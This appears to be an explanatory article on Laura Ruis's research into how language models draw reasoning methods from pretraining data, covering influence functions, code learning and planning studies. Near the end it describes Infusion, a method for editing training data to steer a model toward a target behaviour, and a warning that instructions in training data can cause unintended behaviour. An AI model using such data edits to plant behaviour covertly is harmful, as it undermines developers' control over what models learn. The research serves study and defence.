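Ruis returned to Machine Learning Street Talk for a 78-minute interview released on 20 January 2025. Much of it was about her research on how models reason, but the last half hour or so turned to agency and risk. The chapter list in Metacast's *How Do AI Models Actually Think?* (2025) includes goal-directed behaviour in language models, how to define and measure agency, AI safety and ways for society to control AI, and the risks that may emerge as AI systems become more capable. Agency was already a subject of her research. ML Anthology lists her as first author of a 2023 workshop paper, *Do LLMs Selectively Encode the Goal of an Agent's Reach?*

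## How models learn to reason from their training data

Ruis and Lake could trace their gSCAN gains to a single invented adverb because they had written the training data. Nobody can do this by hand for an LLM. Its pretraining text is so large that it may well contain a test question or its answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model worked it out.

A model asked to compute (7 − 4) × 7 might write that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 × 7 = 21. It may be recalling both results from its pretraining data, as it would recall the height of Mount Everest, or it may be applying a method it learned for such calculations. Knowledge of how to carry out a kind of task is called procedural knowledge.

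Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Ruis led the study while at Cohere. In the team's accompanying blog post, she writes that she expected models to rely on remembered answers and was surprised to find the opposite.

### Measuring a document's influence

The direct way to learn whether a document contributed to a model's answer is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less likely. For an LLM, this would mean repeating pretraining for each document. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining.

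Suppose that document *x* receives a small extra weight ε in training. The best parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) are then

θ*(ε) = argmin over θ of [(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*x*ᵢ, θ) + ε *L*(*x*, θ)],

where *N* is the number of training documents and *L* is the model's error in predicting a document. As ε increases from zero, the parameters start to move at the rate

dθ*/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ*).

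The gradient ∇*L* points in the direction that increases the error on *x* fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters towards predicting *x* better. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error curves in each direction. Its inverse lets the parameters move further where the curve is shallow. To turn this movement into an effect on an answer, the formula multiplies it by the gradient of *f*, the log-probability of that answer:

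influence of *x* = −∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ*).

A positive score means that learning from the document makes the answer more likely. With a score of 1, the answer's log-probability rises by 1, so the answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable. Ruis and her co-authors divided each score by the answer's information content, −log *p*(answer | question), so they could compare long answers with short ones.

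The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so Ruis and her co-authors used an approximation called EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues had adapted to LLMs in 2023. The approximation still required estimating about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model and 320 billion for the larger one. It also covers only the feed-forward layers and treats attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, as fixed.

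The calculation requires a gradient for every document, so ranking the full training set for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining. The team therefore sampled 5 million documents, spread evenly over the course of training, with 512 tokens each.

Cohere's two Command R models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (7B and 35B) and the same pretraining data. Each model answered 100 questions:

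- 40 factual questions, half of which the model got right
- 40 reasoning questions: 20 on the slope of a line for both models, plus 20 on two-step arithmetic for the 7B model and 20 linear equations for the 35B model
- 20 control questions that look like the others but need no recall or reasoning, such as one that gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks what the slope is.

### Answers and methods

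For each question, the team checked whether the 500 most influential documents contained the answer. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases where the steps were in separate documents. The table gives the results for questions the models answered correctly.

| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7% | 0% |

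The 7% represents only two questions. For the question about the height of Everest, by contrast, the answer appeared in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7. The factual figure is lower for the 35B model, probably because its questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

These results would mean little if the sample didn't contain the answers to the reasoning questions. For arithmetic, a search of the wider sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 questions, in documents ranked outside the top 500. One document containing 5 + 4 = 9, for example, ranked 2,140th for the question that needed it. For slopes and equations, the search found answers to only three steps, so the evidence against retrieval comes mainly from arithmetic.

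The evidence for a learned method is clearest in the slope questions. The slope of a line through two points is (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents containing this formula, or code that calculates the slope, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and all 20 with the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line.

A document that teaches a method should help with every question that needs the method. To test this, Ruis and her colleagues measured how closely the 5 million documents' scores for one question correlated with their scores for another. Pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 in the 7B model, compared with 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. The control question about the slope of −22 had an average correlation of 0.05 with the slope questions.

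Individual documents also tended to have less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, which suggests that the models drew a little from many documents when reasoning. In the 35B model, however, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. The team thought this might be noise, because the top document for one slope question was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

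Code was also prominent. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the top 50 documents for reasoning 50 times as often as chance would predict for the 7B model, and 62 times as often for the 35B model. But code was also common among the documents with the most negative scores, and among the top documents for control questions that needed no reasoning. Code clearly affects these answers, but the study does not establish which code helps or why.

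### How strong the evidence is

Formatting explains some of the correlation. Two slope questions whose answers differed only in the numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while another pair, where one answer had fewer line breaks, had a correlation of 0.55. To allow for this, the team counted how many of the 190 pairs of questions in each task had a higher correlation than any pair that matched a question from that task with an unrelated one. The count was 138 for slopes in the 35B model, 120 for slopes in the 7B model, 84 for arithmetic and 34 for equations. They concluded that superficial features explained most of the correlation for equations.

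The sample is another weakness. If it missed rare documents that the models rely on, the opposite conclusion could be correct. Ruis and her co-authors thought this unlikely because the top documents were obviously relevant, and because subtracting and multiplying small numbers doesn't seem to depend on rare text. Their argument is persuasive for arithmetic, but the study can't rule out the possibility.

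The scores are only estimates. To check them, the team fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removed the 2,000 most influential ones and trained it again. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. When a simpler method, which compares gradients without the Hessian, chose the 2,000 to remove, accuracy was 43%. This suggests the scores pick out examples that matter in fine-tuning, but the team did not run the same check on pretraining, which would have taken an enormous amount of compute.

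In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) criticise studies of pretraining data, including Ruis's, for not verifying that high-scoring examples have the property that matters for the answer. An example might score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

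This makes it harder to say why any one document is influential. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is probably more reliable, since errors in the method should affect both. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of actually changing the data. Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment exactly because Cohere's pretraining data is private.

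Ruis and her colleagues concluded that developers may not need to cover every case in pretraining if they include enough data that demonstrates methods. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It found that training models on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary pretraining improved their later learning from language, code and mathematics. Such data is very different from a textbook explanation of slopes, but the experiment tested the effect of changing the training directly rather than estimating it.

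In the blog post, Ruis and colleagues say that LLMs can learn a general method even though there is evidence that their reasoning is brittle. A model may learn a general method for one task and memorise answers for another, especially if the same answers appear very often in its training text. Its reasoning still depends on the statistics of that text, and it doesn't apply rules to variables as a computer program does.

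Ruis and her co-authors found no evidence that documents about one kind of reasoning helped models with another, for instance that documents about solving equations helped them calculate slopes. A model that needs separate data for each method generalises much less than a person does. Ruis hoped that code might help with many tasks at once. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports a narrower kind of transfer, in which models that learned invented algorithms in Python could use them in other programming languages.

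### Learning programs from source code

The 2024 study could not show whether reading code is enough to learn what the code does. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) tested this by controlling what the model read. Jonathan Cook and Silvia Sapora of Oxford were joint lead authors, and Ruis was last author. The paper appeared under a new title at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

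The team generated short Python functions that turn one whole number into another. For 100 functions, they trained the model on the source code and worked examples of running it. For another 100, they trained it on only the code. They then tested whether the model could run the code-only functions on given inputs without the code in the prompt.

Training used two kinds of error. With *c* for a prompt that identifies the function, *s* for its code, *x* for an input and *y* for the worked solution, they are

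−log *p*(*s* | *c*) for predicting the code, and
−log *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) for running it.

The code-only functions never contributed to the error for running code, so the model had to work out their behaviour from the text alone.

When Qwen3-14B first studied some functions with examples and then read others only as code, it ran the code-only functions correctly 37% of the time. Either stage alone produced little or no ability. When the model instead read all the code before seeing any examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outputs worked better than having it imitate worked solutions, because imitation at first led it to memorise them.

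After the preparatory stage, the models learned as much from one function's code as from up to 100 worked examples, and more than from an English description of the same function. In a further experiment, GPT-4o learned new ciphers from their code and performed more evenly across letter shifts than after training on examples that mostly used a few common shifts. Learning the rule may make a model less brittle, because it then depends less on which cases are frequent.

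Still, 37% is modest, and the models did better when the code was in the prompt. The experiment shows that a written procedure can be enough to teach a model a new skill if other training has taught it to turn procedures into actions. Cook and colleagues also see a safety problem, because instructions in training data could cause behaviour that developers never intended, and they recommend careful filtering.

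### Changing behaviour through training data

*Infusion*, by Rosser and colleagues, uses influence functions to estimate which small edits to existing training data would make a desired behaviour more likely. This reverses the approach of the 2024 study, which started with an answer and looked for the documents that influenced it.

Editing training images to make a target label more probable worked reliably on small image classifiers. In each of 2,000 trials, the team edited 100 of 45,000 training images and retrained the classifier for one last pass through the data. The target label always became more probable, and the share of cases in which it was the classifier's top choice rose from 10% to 37%. This is evidence that influence estimates can predict the effect of actually changing the training data, at least in small models.

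*Infusion*'s experiments on language models were preliminary, and the effects were weak. The method mostly strengthened tendencies that a model already had, and was less effective at changing answers the model was confident about. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also notes that the reliable changes were confined to images. *Infusion* therefore doesn't show that anyone could steer a large language model in this way, but it does give developers a reason to check training data for more than explicit examples of bad behaviour.

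### Finding a method without seeing one

In the star-graph experiments of Xu and colleagues, models could carry out longer plans than they could discover in training. A model first learned to name any point next to the centre, in effect guessing a branch. It then either discovered how to trace the whole path or stayed at chance. When the tiny network planned successfully on puzzles with three or more branches, its attention moved backwards from the target to the centre, as it would if it were retracing the path.

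The mistakes also suggest that the models had learned a real method. On puzzles longer than those in training, fine-tuned models often chose the right branch but named the wrong point on it. This kind of mistake accounted for 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The models seem to have started tracing the path correctly but stopped too soon.

Larger models could handle more branches but could plan few additional steps. Qwen2.5-7B solved ten-branch puzzles that the tiny network could not, but also failed to learn to plan four steps. Demonstrations helped more than size did. When the team taught the tiny network to write out its steps and then gradually removed them from training, it could silently plan six steps on two-branch puzzles, up from three. The network had not learned the method from feedback on final answers alone, which fits the 2024 advice to include procedures in training data.

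### Reinforcement learning and current reasoning models

The Command R models in the 2024 study had undergone pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but the analysis covered only the pretraining. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so pretraining documents can explain only part of what a current model does.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to study how the two stages of training interact. The researchers pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on artificial examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. Models that had predicted their pretraining text better performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, and a billion-parameter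 model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, but on hard puzzles it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before. The 2024 finding probably still holds for what models learn in pretraining, but it can't explain how a reasoning model reaches solutions it would almost never have produced before reinforcement learning. Tracing the origins of those solutions would require influence estimates for the later training as well.
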